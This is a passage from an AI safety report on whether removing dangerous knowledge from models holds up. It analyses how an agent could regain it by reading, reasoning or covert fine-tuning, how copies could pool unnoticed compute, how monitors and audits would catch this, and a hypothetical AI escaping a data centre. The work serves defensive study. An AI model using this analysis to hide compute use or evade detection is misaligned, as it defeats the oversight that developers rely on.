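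Removal gives strong protection only for knowledge that the agent can neither look up nor derive. Virology is one of Roger's best candidates for removal, but an agent with access to a library of papers can read much of it there. An agent that reads internal messages may also learn a great deal about its own situation. Roger accepts that removal cannot stop a system from relearning information from its context or rediscovering it. He expects this problem to grow as AI systems become more powerful, and does not think the approach would work against a radically superintelligent one.

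Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, are more doubtful. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A developer can remove the dangerous facts but leave harmless ones from which the model can rebuild the capability. For example, a model might reconstruct a software exploit from basic programming concepts, or use the chemistry it still knows to replace a removed method of making a dangerous chemical. They also warn that a model could rebuild a capability gradually as it operates, which tests run just after unlearning would miss.

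Barez and colleagues give these as examples of what might happen, and do not measure how often it does or how much effort it takes. Their point is compatible with Roger's because the two are mostly about different kinds of knowledge. An agent cannot work out by reasoning alone who runs a laboratory, or which mutation changed a virus's behaviour in an unpublished experiment. General methods are easier to rebuild, and the models rebuilt 11 of the 20 algorithms.

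The safety case depends on how much of the dangerous capability consists of facts that the agent would have to observe. In cybersecurity, an agent can often test a guess on a computer within seconds and use the result to choose its next one. In biology, it may need a laboratory to find out whether an idea works, so the slack claim is easier to defend there, unless the agent can find the experimental results in writing. Wrong guesses can also be risky for the agent. Roger imagines a system that is trying to break out of a data centre and has learned of many vulnerabilities, 90% of which are fake. It can't tell which are real, and testing a fake one would probably expose it.

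### How large is the slack?

Training is the easiest route to compare with slack, because the organisation can count both in chip-hours. If an organisation has N chips and cannot explain a share *u* of their use, the slack per day is

s = N × 24 × u.

If an organisation has 10,000 chips and cannot explain 1% of their use, the unexplained use comes to 2,400 chip-hours a day, worth $9,600 at $4 per chip-hour. The 1% is illustrative, and the true share will differ between organisations. Crashed jobs, forgotten experiments and poor labelling could all contribute to it.

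The table compares this slack with several recovery and training runs. The last column assumes much stricter accounting, with only 0.01% unexplained, which is equivalent to knowing what every chip except one is doing. The figures for the model trained with 10^26 operations come from the earlier hypothetical example, in which recovery takes the same share of training as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

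| Run | Chip-hours | Days of slack at 1% | Days of slack at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the largest protein model | 20 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 34 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 15,600 | 6.5 | 650 |
| Restoring a model trained with 10^26 operations | 45,000 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Training that model from scratch | 83 million | 34,000 | 3.4 million |

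At 1%, restoring the protein model takes less than a hundredth of one day's slack, and the agent could train a new 6.9-billion-parameter model without the filter in about a week. Under stricter accounting, training the new model would take almost two years, but the two small recoveries would still fit within two days. The slack claim therefore fails for small models in an organisation of this size under any realistic accounting.

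The claim might hold for the largest models, because retraining one from scratch on 1% of the chips would take 94 years. But restoring a capability by fine-tuning would take only 19 days in the hypothetical example, though that estimate could be too high or too low by a large factor. An agent also may not need to restore a model of its own size if a small specialised model can supply the missing knowledge.

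These figures apply only if the agent can start jobs on the chips and has the data to train on. An organisation that doesn't let the agent start jobs prevents this kind of retraining, however much slack the organisation has.

### Spending adds up

A daily limit protects an organisation only if the agent cannot carry progress over from one day to the next. Suppose that each copy of the agent can use *q* chip-hours a day before anyone asks questions, that *n* copies can share their work, and that the organisation wipes everything they have saved every W days. The most they can spend on one recovery is

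S = W × min(n × q, s),

and the slack claim requires C(agent, k) to be greater than S. The smaller of the two terms applies because the organisation might notice either a single copy's use or the total.

At one chip-hour a day each, 1,000 copies could together use 1,000 chip-hours a day. That would be enough for the *Deep Ignorance* attack within the first hour's worth of slack, and in 16 days they could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The organisation could prevent them from finishing that training by wiping their storage every week, because they would never get beyond 7,000 chip-hours. Without any wipes, W would have no limit and they could eventually complete any attack that needs a finite amount of compute.

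To combine their work, the copies need somewhere to store it. The weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the saved state of a half-finished training run takes up more. One copy could train for an hour and save the file for the next copy to continue. If the copies have no shared storage and no way to communicate, each has to reacquire the capability alone, and the limit falls from W × n × q to W × q.

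Sharing also reduces the effort the other routes take. Once one copy has found a useful paper and saved a summary, all the others can read it. The copies' working time also adds up: if each of 1,000 copies can spend 1% of its time on something unrelated to its task, together they have ten agent-days of unexplained reasoning every day.

Wiping an agent's memory resets its progress only if the wipe removes every copy of what the agent has learned. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists places where information can survive after the original record is deleted, including search indexes, long-term memories, caches and tool states. Lin and colleagues describe how a private fact can pass from a conversation into a summary, and from there into an index or a user profile. Deleting the conversation but keeping the summary therefore does not reset the agent's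 progress.

### Evidence for a slack claim

A developer or deploying organisation needs to list the agent's routes to a removed capability before it can say what the easiest one requires. Xu and colleagues argue that evidence of removal from a model doesn't establish removal from the system built around it, and that evaluators should list every path by which the information could return. If evaluators know of a path but cannot inspect it, they should record it as untested, and a missing test leaves the claim of removal from the system unsupported. For an agent, the list should cover each document store, tool, memory and computing permission, and any other agent that can send it messages.

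Evaluators then need to measure the cost of each route on the list. For reading, they can compare the agent's performance with and without its usual tools, on tasks that require skill as well as on questions of fact. For reasoning, they can adapt the re-derivation trial proposed in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), which gives an unlearned model a set of permitted premises and asks it to derive the missing result. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests then verifies the answer. The trial is meant to test whether models can make discoveries, but evaluators could also record how much working time each success took. The trial excludes successes that drew on leftover traces of the removed material, but evaluators would have to count them, since a deployed agent could use those traces too. For training, they can use the fine-tuning measurements, with the same margin for attacks that testers have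 missed.

The organisation must also measure its slack, the amount of compute an agent could use without being noticed, because administrators may be wrong about what they would notice. It could have a team start unexplained jobs of increasing size, spread some of them over many accounts, and record which ones someone questions. The largest total that nobody questions is a lower bound on the slack, since a more careful agent might hide more. If the slack is too large, tracking compute use better may reduce it faster than removing the capability more thoroughly could raise the cost of reacquiring it.

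Finally, the safety case needs to limit accumulation through a fixed schedule for wiping storage, a cap on how many copies of the agent can share work, and records that total resource use over weeks as well as days. These limits don't help when the agent can regain the capability by reading, because reading uses so few resources that it would fit within any realistic slack. If the knowledge exists in writing, the organisation has to keep the source out of the agent's reach or rely on noticing when the agent opens it.

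## Would monitoring detect reacquisition in time?

Under the detection claim, someone may be able to afford to restore a removed capability, but the developer or host would notice and stop the attempt before it succeeded. The cost of restoration then matters only because the work takes time and leaves traces. At the costs measured so far, the time is short. Fine-tuning can restore a removed capability in a small model in a few hours on one machine, and many organisations take far longer to notice a problem and act on it. The claim is most plausible for a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because the company can test each model before handing it over.

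The condition for the claim is

T_left > T_detect + T_respond.

T_left is the time from the first visible step to a usable capability. T_detect is the time until someone recognises what is happening, and T_respond is the time from then until someone stops it.

### Delay counts only after detection

People who protect buildings have used this condition for decades. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), written at Sandia National Laboratories, divides protection into detection, delay and response. A thick door gives guards time to arrive only if an alarm has already alerted them, so delay before detection is "of no value".

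In the manual, Whitehead and colleagues measure protection by the probability of detecting an intruder while the guards still have time to intervene. They call the last such moment the critical detection point. They reject two simple measures. Comparing the total delay with the guards' response time does not account for the chance that nobody notices the intruder, and the total probability of detection includes detections that come too late.

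The same calculation works for an agent that might restore a removed capability. The figures in this example are invented, and any detection happens at the start of a step.

| Step | Duration | Chance of detection | Time left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening documents on the subject | 6 hours | 30% | 11.5 hours |
| Turning them into training data | 3 hours | 20% | 5.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 2.5 hours | 50% | 2.5 hours |

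The chance of detecting the attempt at some point is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 72%. If the response takes four hours, an alarm at the start of fine-tuning comes too late, so the chance of detection in time is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Cutting the response to two hours would raise the chance of detection in time to 72%, even if detection did not improve.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) recommends placing detection near the perimeter and delay near the target. For an agent, this would mean monitoring access to documents on the removed subject and holding new training jobs until someone approves them. But an organisation can detect the early steps of reacquisition only if they happen on its own systems. If a customer prepares the training data elsewhere, the developer can't detect this until the customer uploads the data.

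### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

Nuclear safeguards apply similar reasoning over weeks and months. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb (the conversion time). The glossary also sets detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

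| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these metals | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are for a country that has already built the facilities, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon. For a detection claim, the developer similarly needs to assume that the attacker has the training data and working software ready before the first visible step. Otherwise the developer would be counting on preparation time that it cannot observe.

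Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal, noting that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month detection goal is therefore too long. Cochran adds that even detection within the conversion time would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, or for the IAEA to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an AI system by setting the interval between checks equal to the recovery time, which may leave no time to respond.

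Even monitoring that detects reacquisition late can deter it. One of the IAEA's aims is deterrence through the risk of early detection, whereas Whitehead and colleagues leave deterrence out of their analysis because it is almost impossible to measure. A customer whose identity the developer has verified might fear being caught, but it is much less clear that an agent would, so leaving deterrence out is the safer choice for a safety case.

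The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a large amount of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. Frequent inspections address abrupt diversion, and a periodic balance of all the material addresses protracted diversion. An organisation that runs agents likewise needs both quick checks on individual jobs and the totals over weeks that a slack claim requires.

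### A recovery that takes two and a half hours

Restoring the largest protein model took about 20 hours on one chip, so it would take about two and a half hours on a machine with eight. If someone reviews the job records once a day, a job that starts at a random time has only about a 10% chance of still running at the next review, so the reviewer would usually discover it after the model was finished.

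Suppose that the organisation needs up to a day to detect the job and another day to stop it. T_left must then exceed 48 hours, so on eight chips the recovery would have to need more than 8 × 48 = 384 chip-hours. For a job that needs H chip-hours and runs on G chips, the condition is

H > G × (T_detect + T_respond).

The table applies this to runs whose chip-hours are already known or estimated. It assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips.

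| Run | Chip-hours | Time on 8 chips | Time on 256 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the largest protein model | 20 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 34 | 4.3 hours | 8 minutes |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 15,600 | 81 days | 2.5 days |
| Restoring the hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations | 45,000 | 234 days | 7 days |
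| Minimum for a two-day detection and response | | 384 chip-hours | 12,288 chip-hours |

Using more chips shortens the run without changing the total chip-hours. Anyone claiming that monitoring would detect reacquisition in time must therefore state how many chips the actor can use at once. An organisation can gain time for detection by limiting that number.

For the two small recoveries, detection and at least the first response would have to be automatic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends responding to a suspicious event by pausing the agent's tools, requiring human approval for further actions and revoking its temporary credentials. *AIR* (2026) builds checks and responses into the agent's own working loop. It notes that detection and containment in conventional security often take days to months, which would be far too slow for a recovery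 that takes hours.

An automatic monitor also has to keep up with the system it watches. In 34 tasks from *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), language models read the logs of running software to find faults such as memory leaks. In one configuration, a model spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. Agents that could keep reading while they reasoned were much faster than agents that worked one step at a time, and about as accurate.

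A developer could choose a later deadline, because restoring a capability does not cause harm by itself. If the host finds a restored model the next day, it can still prevent harm by deleting the model, provided nobody has copied it or obtained what they needed from it. The 2025 misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on a deadline of this kind, with a response time of one month. They call the month arbitrary, accept that it would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave such fast threats as an open problem. A detection claim with a later deadline therefore also needs evidence about how quickly someone could use the restored capability.

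### Cost and visibility

A route to reacquisition that takes more resources is not necessarily easier to detect. In a laboratory that trains models every day, a week-long training job may attract no attention, and a dataset of virology papers may belong to a legitimate project. Opening one restricted document takes an agent almost no computing time, but it leaves a log entry that identifies the document, and that entry will stand out if few tasks require the document.

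The same job is also more visible in a small organisation than in a large one. Twenty chip-hours is about 10% of a day's capacity on eight chips, but less than 0.01% on 10,000. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plants. Cochran estimates that a pilot plant reprocessing 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year cannot account precisely for 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as potentially enough for a bomb, and some commercial plants are ten times as large as the pilot plant.

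A safety case therefore cannot use cost as a measure of visibility. The developer has to list the trace that each route to reacquisition leaves, who sees it and how it differs from normal activity. *SoK* recommends recording prompts, retrieved sources, tool calls and costs in tamper-evident logs with synchronised timestamps. The organisation can then learn what is normal for each deployment and look for deviations.

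### What repeated checks add

One unreliable check may be enough if the organisation can repeat it. If each check has a probability *p* of detecting an attempt, and the checks fail independently, the probability that at least one of *n* checks succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA used 90% as its "high" detection probability and 20% as its "low" one. Eleven independent checks, each with a 20% chance of detection, would together have a 91% chance of at least one detection.

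Only checks before the critical detection point count towards *n*. If a recovery takes 19 days, as in the slack calculation for the largest model, and the response takes one day, there is time for 18 daily checks. If each has a 20% chance of detecting the attempt, the probability of detecting it in time would be 98%. A recovery that takes two and a half hours might finish before the first check.

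The value of *p* depends on two steps, which the IAEA's 2022 glossary calls selection and identification. Inspectors have to examine the right item, and then their measurement has to show that something is wrong with it. Suppose that reviewers examine a random 10% of an organisation's jobs each day and would recognise a recovery attempt 60% of the time when they see one. The chance of detection is then 6% a day, and only 46% over ten days of independent checks.

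The formula fails if the checks share a blind spot. The IAEA makes the same distinction for measurements: repeating them reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale. If a share *b* of attempts is invisible to every check, the probability becomes

P = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

If *b* is 30%, repeating the same check cannot raise the probability of detection above 70%, because repetition does not help with attempts the monitor cannot detect. A different kind of check might help, such as comparing chip use with approved projects in addition to reading the agent's prompts.

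### False alarms use up the time

An alarm is only useful if someone can tell that it is real. Whitehead and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only after a person has assessed it, so T_detect includes the time the alarm waits for a reviewer.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a detector that classifies prompts by how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. It wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. The rate was zero for programming prompts but 2.9% to 6.1% for a collection of general instructions.

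Even the average false alarm rate of 1.2% would overwhelm reviewers at a large service. If users send a million prompts a day, it would produce about 12,000 false alarms. If ten of the prompts belong to a recovery attempt and the detector flags them all, only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. At five minutes per alarm, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, which is 125 people working eight hours each. With fewer reviewers, the queue would grow and T_detect would increase.

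One way to reduce false alarms is to require two different alarms within a short time. For two unrelated sensors that produce N₁ and N₂ false alarms an hour, Whitehead and colleagues give the combined rate as (T/60) × N₁ × N₂, where T is the permitted interval in minutes. If each sensor had two false alarms an hour and the interval were one minute, the pair would produce one false alarm every 15 hours. But more real attempts would go unnoticed. If each sensor independently detects 80% of attempts, both detect only 64%.

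### Testing whether the knowledge has returned

A developer can also test for the capability directly, however it was restored. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes checking for relearning by fine-tuning the system on questions and answers related to the removed facts. If the facts had returned, the developer would reset the system or erase the facts again.

They think the approach could work even for very capable systems, because some attacks require particular facts, such as details of a server's operating system. But they rate the resulting argument as only weak to moderate. Many ways of defeating controls, such as persuading people to help, do not depend on specific facts, and erasing the underlying skills might damage the model's general reasoning.

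These tests must also satisfy the timing condition. If the developer tests weekly and a capability returns at a random moment, the system will have it for an average of three and a half days before the next test. The developer has to test the whole system, with its usual tools and memory, because the knowledge may have returned outside the weights.

Testing a model by fine-tuning it can itself restore the removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid most of the effect of RMU, so a model that had relearned nothing during deployment could still fail the test. To account for this, the developer could fine-tune a copy saved before deployment in the same way and compare the results. Both tests should use isolated copies that the developer deletes afterwards, since either copy may end up with the dangerous capability.

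When a test does find the knowledge, restoring the clean copy is safer than unlearning it again, because unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights. But restoring the copy also discards anything useful the system has learned since the copy was made. Unless the developer finds and removes the source of the knowledge, the system may learn it again.

### What a fine-tuning provider can see

A company that fine-tunes models for customers sees far more than most defenders. It has the uploaded dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it can monitor later requests if it also hosts the fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how well an AI auditor could use the dataset and the two models. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read and summarise the data, question both models, run safety tests and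 write code before giving each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. Basic content moderation of the datasets had not detected any of the harmful models. With all its tools, the auditor detected harmful fine-tuning 56.2% of the time at a false alarm rate of 1%. That false alarm rate is imprecise because it reflects only one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to eliminate false alarms, detection fell to 6.2%, although a smaller set of tools achieved 45.3%.

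Repeating the audit might help. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of detecting a harmful job, three audits would detect 92% of harmful jobs, with about 3% false alarms. But repetition would add nothing if the auditor always recognised some kinds of attack and never recognised others, which could produce the same 56.2% average. Egler and colleagues found that the auditor could identify every attack with at least one set of tools, so the benefit of repetition is probably somewhere between these two cases.

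The harmful fine-tuning jobs in the study were designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, not to restore missing knowledge. Reacquisition may be easier to detect because the provider knows which subject it removed. The provider can search the dataset for that subject and test the model's knowledge of it before and after fine-tuning. But legitimate customers also train models on biology, and one of the study's harmless datasets concerned proteins involved in disease.

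Tests for harmful behaviour are a poor substitute for tests of knowledge. In *CANARY* (2026), a test of models' outputs reacted to harmful medical advice in the training data only when that advice made up at least 7.5% of the data. It did not react to harmless data that changed the model's persona. Training on accurate scientific papers could restore a removed capability without making the model's advice harmful, so such a test might not react to those papers either.

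The provider's greatest advantage is that it can withhold the finished model until the audit is complete. The customer cannot use the capability until then, so T_left is as long as the provider wants, and the claim depends on the detection rate rather than the speed of detection. After release, the provider can still watch for harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied simple detectors, fitted to the internal activity of eight original models, to 138 fine-tuned versions. The detectors could separate harmful from harmless requests in every version, even those that complied with most harmful requests. All the fine-tuning data was harmless, so the result may not hold for a customer trying to restore a dangerous capability.

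Publishing the weights removes all these advantages. T_detect then has no upper limit, so the detection claim fails however well the developer monitors its own servers. The same is true after a theft of the weights, or after a fine-tuning provider lets a customer download a restored model.

### Evidence for a detection claim

The best evidence would come from staged exercises. Whitehead and colleagues list force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers test a site's guards, as one way to estimate how often the guards would succeed. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of a harmless subject and have a team try to restore it by each available route while the usual staff are on duty. The team would record when someone noticed, when someone stopped the attempt, and whether the model had reached the recovery criterion by then. If staff stopped all of 29 independent attempts in time,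 the developer could be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 90%, but only for the kinds of attempt tested.

The developer needs to measure response times separately, including at night and during holidays, and the slowest times matter more than the average. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before deployment. Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a job or suspend a customer immediately, because waiting for a meeting to decide would add to T_respond.

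The developer should also report the false alarm rate on ordinary activity, the number of alarms that reviewers can assess in a day, and whether different checks missed the same staged attempts. The first two show whether the detection rate would hold in normal use, and the third shows whether the formula for repeated checks applies.

Finally, the claim needs a minimum recovery time, which is as hard to establish as a minimum cost. If someone found a method that needed a tenth of the computing time, the two-and-a-half-hour recovery would take 15 minutes, and monitoring designed around the slower attack would detect the recovery only after it had finished.

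## How long does a cost claim stay true?

A developer measures reacquisition cost before release, but attackers can wait for better methods, cheaper chips and newer models. The cost will probably fall, so any claim that it exceeds a limit needs an expiry date. If the cost fell threefold each year for the hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations, the budget, slack and detection claims worked out below would all become false in less than two years, even if we allowed no margin for attacks that testers have missed.

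### General progress makes a missing skill cheaper to learn

Part of the decline comes from improvement in the models themselves. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training for one skill at a time, let the model improve at everything else, and then restored it. They used chess and Othello games, nested brackets, molecules written as text strings (SMILES notation) and web text, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

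The main chess skill was answering a check, which arises on about 7% of boards. In most experiments the games still contained the replies to check, but training ignored the model's predictions of those replies. The researchers tracked general progress by background loss, the model's prediction error on new text, leaving out the places where the withheld skill matters. A lower background loss means a better model.

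As the models improved, withholding the skill seemed to become more effective. Over one stretch of training, a fully trained chess model's odds of choosing a legal reply rather than an unsafe one grew fivefold. For a model never trained on replies to check, they grew only 1.5-fold. If a filter leaves a fraction *f* of the examples, the odds in a given position lie between these two extremes:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

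For example, if the odds of a legal reply are 9 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none, a filter that leaves 10% of the examples gives odds of 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance. This formula was accurate for checks in chess and for capital cities in the 7-billion-parameter models, but the other skills needed an adjustment.

The models had nevertheless learned much of the withheld skill from the rest of their training, so they had little left to learn once the missing training was restored. In one experiment, the training data excluded every game that contained a check. When these models were first tested on checks, their top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Their main weakness was giving too much probability to illegal moves.

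### Why a low score predicts cost poorly

The researchers then reintroduced the training at different points and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. They divided this count by the number of tokens a model of the same size needed to learn the skill from scratch.

The best predictor of this cost was a quantity they call logit distance. To find it, take a model of the same size that has had the skill's training all along, at the same background loss, and see how far it is from the required level. The distance is

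x = ln(odds at the required level) − ln(odds of the comparison model).

Suppose the required level is 60% (odds of 1.5) and the comparison model is at 80% (odds of 4). Then *x* is ln(1.5/4), or about −1. The comparison model is about one logit above the required level, which Marosi and Antal call a surplus.

Each logit of surplus cut the cost about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in SMILES. A single line fitted to all three gives

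cost = 10^(−0.53 + 0.97x), for x below zero.

With no surplus, a model needs about 30% of the original tokens. With one logit of surplus it needs about 3%, and with two about 0.3%.

A model's score on the missing skill barely predicted how much training the model would need to learn it. In pairs drawn from 207 runs where the model scored close to the minimum, the score correctly identified which model would need more training 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Logit distance was right 85% of the time. Models without the skill all score badly, but some have learned far more of what it builds on. A developer who shows that a filtered model fails a biology test has therefore shown very little about how much training it would take to teach the model biology.

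Logit distance is hard to use in a safety case because it requires a comparison model trained on the dangerous material. A developer can measure background loss without such a model, and it ordered 77% of the pairs correctly.

In the clearest larger-scale example, Marosi and Antal trained two 7-billion-parameter models without the training signal for capital cities, then restored it at six points. The prices below again assume an H100 at 34% utilisation and $4 an hour.

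| General training before the return | Tokens to relearn capitals | Share of the original tokens | Compute price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens or less | More than 592M | More than 35% | More than $80 |
| 1.5 billion tokens | 254M and 363M | 15% and 22% | $35 and $50 |
| 2.1 billion tokens | 183M and 200M | 11% and 12% | $25 and $28 |
| 3.4 billion tokens | 30M and 18M | 1.8% and 1.1% | $4 and $2 |

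General training slightly more than doubled between the second row and the last, while the cost of relearning fell 8-fold in one model and 21-fold in the other. These models had very little training for their size, so the same rate may not apply to commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

This kind of decline matters when the developer updates the model or trains a successor, so a cost measured on one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. It may also matter when other people continue training a published model on harmless text. It does not affect a published model that nobody trains further, because that model's background loss is fixed.

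### A control with scrambled answers

A well-trained model might learn anything faster, in which case the results would be weak evidence about the withheld skill. To test this, Marosi and Antal scrambled the answers, using a fixed rule to replace every correct reply to check with a different move. The task was just as regular but no longer made sense as chess. A model trained from scratch needed the same number of tokens for either version, to within 6%. A model that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled version as for the real one.

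The same happened with capitals. Assigning each country the wrong capital made the capitals 1.3 times as expensive to learn from scratch, but 12 times as expensive at the last point in the table. Most of the saving therefore came from what the models had already learned about chess or geography. These results also suggest that removal lasts longest for facts a model can't predict from its other knowledge, such as an unpublished laboratory result, because general progress does little to make them easier to learn.

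### Skills that a model once had

The number of tokens needed to train the skill also depended on whether the model had lost it or never learned it. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned and then lost it, even when both started from the same score. The factor was 4 to 11 in SMILES. It was only 0.8 to 2.7 in web text, partly because the removal methods had not lowered the skill as far.

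Some chess models that had unlearned how to reply to check recovered the skill without seeing any examples of it. They had unlearned it by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its predictions worse. Twelve steps of ordinary training without such examples brought the probability of a legal reply rather than an unsafe one back to 81–91%. Models that had never had the skill hardly changed. An unlearned model could therefore lose its protection through routine maintenance.

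Leaks in a filter have a smaller effect of the same kind. Chess models that had kept 3% of the relevant training later needed a quarter as many tokens as models that had kept none. Leaks also helped in a test with Rust, a programming language. The researchers cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share in a 7-billion-parameter model's training, then returned the unfiltered text. The model closed half the gap in its predictions of Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed. Including the Rust text that slipped through the filter, the figure is 28% of the Rust tokens. Closing nine tenths of the gap took far more, 13% of the original tokens.

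An attacker who has recovered a removed capability in one version of a model may not have to retrain each new version. Marosi and Antal recorded how the weights of a 64-million-parameter chess model changed when it learned to respond to checks, then added the same change to later versions from the same training run, with no further training. This worked on every later version they tried, up to one with more than eight times as much training, but not on models that had started from different random weights. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, but a developer who publishes regular updates should test whether a weight change that restored a capability in an old version also restores it in the new one.

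### Does a larger model cost more to restore?

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover a removed capability. If that holds, protection weakens as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models when they measured sequence prediction, which would mean that protection strengthens with size.

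Much of the conflict comes from expressing the tokens needed for recovery as a share of the tokens used in training. The medical study increased training text in proportion to model size, so its largest model was trained on about thirty times as much text as its smallest. The tokens needed for recovery would have had to rise about thirtyfold just to keep the share constant. The protein models were all trained on 315 billion tokens, so any rise in the tokens needed for recovery also raised the share.

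In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide figures that separate the two effects. They filtered medical documents from the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again with training in proportion to size, and fine-tuned the models on medical articles. They also tested a new method, DETER, which combines filtering with one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 training steps. The table compares the smallest and largest models. The shares and compute are calculated from the paper's token counts, and the protein row starts at 150 million parameters because smaller models had recovered by the first test.

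| Study and method | Model size | Tokens to recover | Share of training | Compute to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 113M to 1.03B | 0.13M to 0.10M | Fell 12-fold | Rose 7-fold |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 113M to 1.03B | 0.39M to 2.09M | Fell by about 40% | Rose 49-fold |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 150M to 3B | 260–390M to 790M–1.31B | Rose 2- to 5-fold | Rose 32- to 83-fold |

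For the same filtered medical models, the share fell steeply as model size increased, while the number of tokens barely changed and the compute rose. A safety case should use the compute figure, because compute is what an attacker pays for. In both studies, recovery took more compute for larger models, mainly because they use more compute per token.

The studies still disagree about the number of tokens needed, and the denominator can't explain that. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens, but they needed more. The larger models improved faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this larger gap outweighed the faster improvement. However, the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so the number of tokens may have stopped rising between those sizes.

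Differences in tuning may not explain the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues used one learning rate for fine-tuning at every size, whereas the two medical studies chose the fastest rate for each model. Smaller models can usually tolerate higher rates, so tuning the rate for each protein model might have made the small ones recover sooner and the rise with size even steeper. The subject may matter more, since a model may learn less about viruses from ordinary proteins than about medicine from ordinary text, but nobody has tested this directly.

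The recovery criterion also gets stricter with size, because these studies measure when a filtered model matches an unfiltered model of the same size. Marosi and Antal instead measured the tokens needed to reach a fixed level of skill, and found that this number fell as models progressed. They attribute the medical result to larger models having made more general progress. When they filtered whole subjects from models with 20 to 300 million parameters and measured how quickly half the gap closed, they found no trend with size. A fixed level is the better criterion for a safety case, because the knowledge needed for a biological attack does not increase with model size. By that criterion, size alone is no reason to expect lasting protection.

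DETER shows that developers can also raise the cost. At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing it took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. That is still about 38 seconds on one H100, or four cents, compared with two seconds for filtering. The figures may be low partly because the fine-tuned model was trained on medical articles and the unfiltered model was not, so the fine-tuned model can catch up by learning the articles' style. The advantage also needs the kind of retest that weakened the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because gradient ascent might leave the weights arranged in a way that slows learning only until someone rescales them.

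The trends may not continue at frontier scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that filtering might work better as models grow to a certain size, then worse beyond it. Very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few they find with a search tool.

### Chips, methods, agents and other people's models

The cost of changing a published model's weights varies over time even though the weights stay the same, most simply because the price of computing power changes. The $4 an hour used here is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate from market rates in autumn 2026. Cost is proportional to this price, so a fall to $2 would cut the cost of the hypothetical recovery from $180,000 to $90,000. The price can also rise when chips are scarce, so a developer should not count on a steady decline.

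Attackers can also use the chips more efficiently. The calculations assume that chips run at 34% of peak speed, while Maiwald and colleagues cite measurements of 38–43% for training Meta's Llama 3 models. Reaching 43% would cut the cost by about a fifth, and even perfect efficiency would cut it by less than a factor of three. Better attacks have no such limit, and in the BERT-Tiny experiment, rescaling the weights cut recovery time by a factor of 11 on the same hardware. Such improvements arrive suddenly, so a yearly average may describe them poorly.

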